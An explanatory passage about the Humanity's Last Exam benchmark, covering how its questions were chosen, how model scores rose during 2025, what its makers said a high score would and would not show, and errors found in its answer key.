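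Dan Hendrycks also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 very hard academic questions released in January 2025. The organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the day could answer, which guaranteed low scores at the start, and those models got less than 10%. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5%. The questions need short answers that a program can check, so the exam includes no essays.

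Unusually, the exam's makers said in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own or was an AGI. Pointing out those limits after a model gets full marks would therefore not be moving the goalposts.

At this level, examiners' own mistakes become a problem. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. In Chandra and colleagues' physics tests, several of the model's answers that were first marked wrong turned out to be right and revealed errors in the human solutions.
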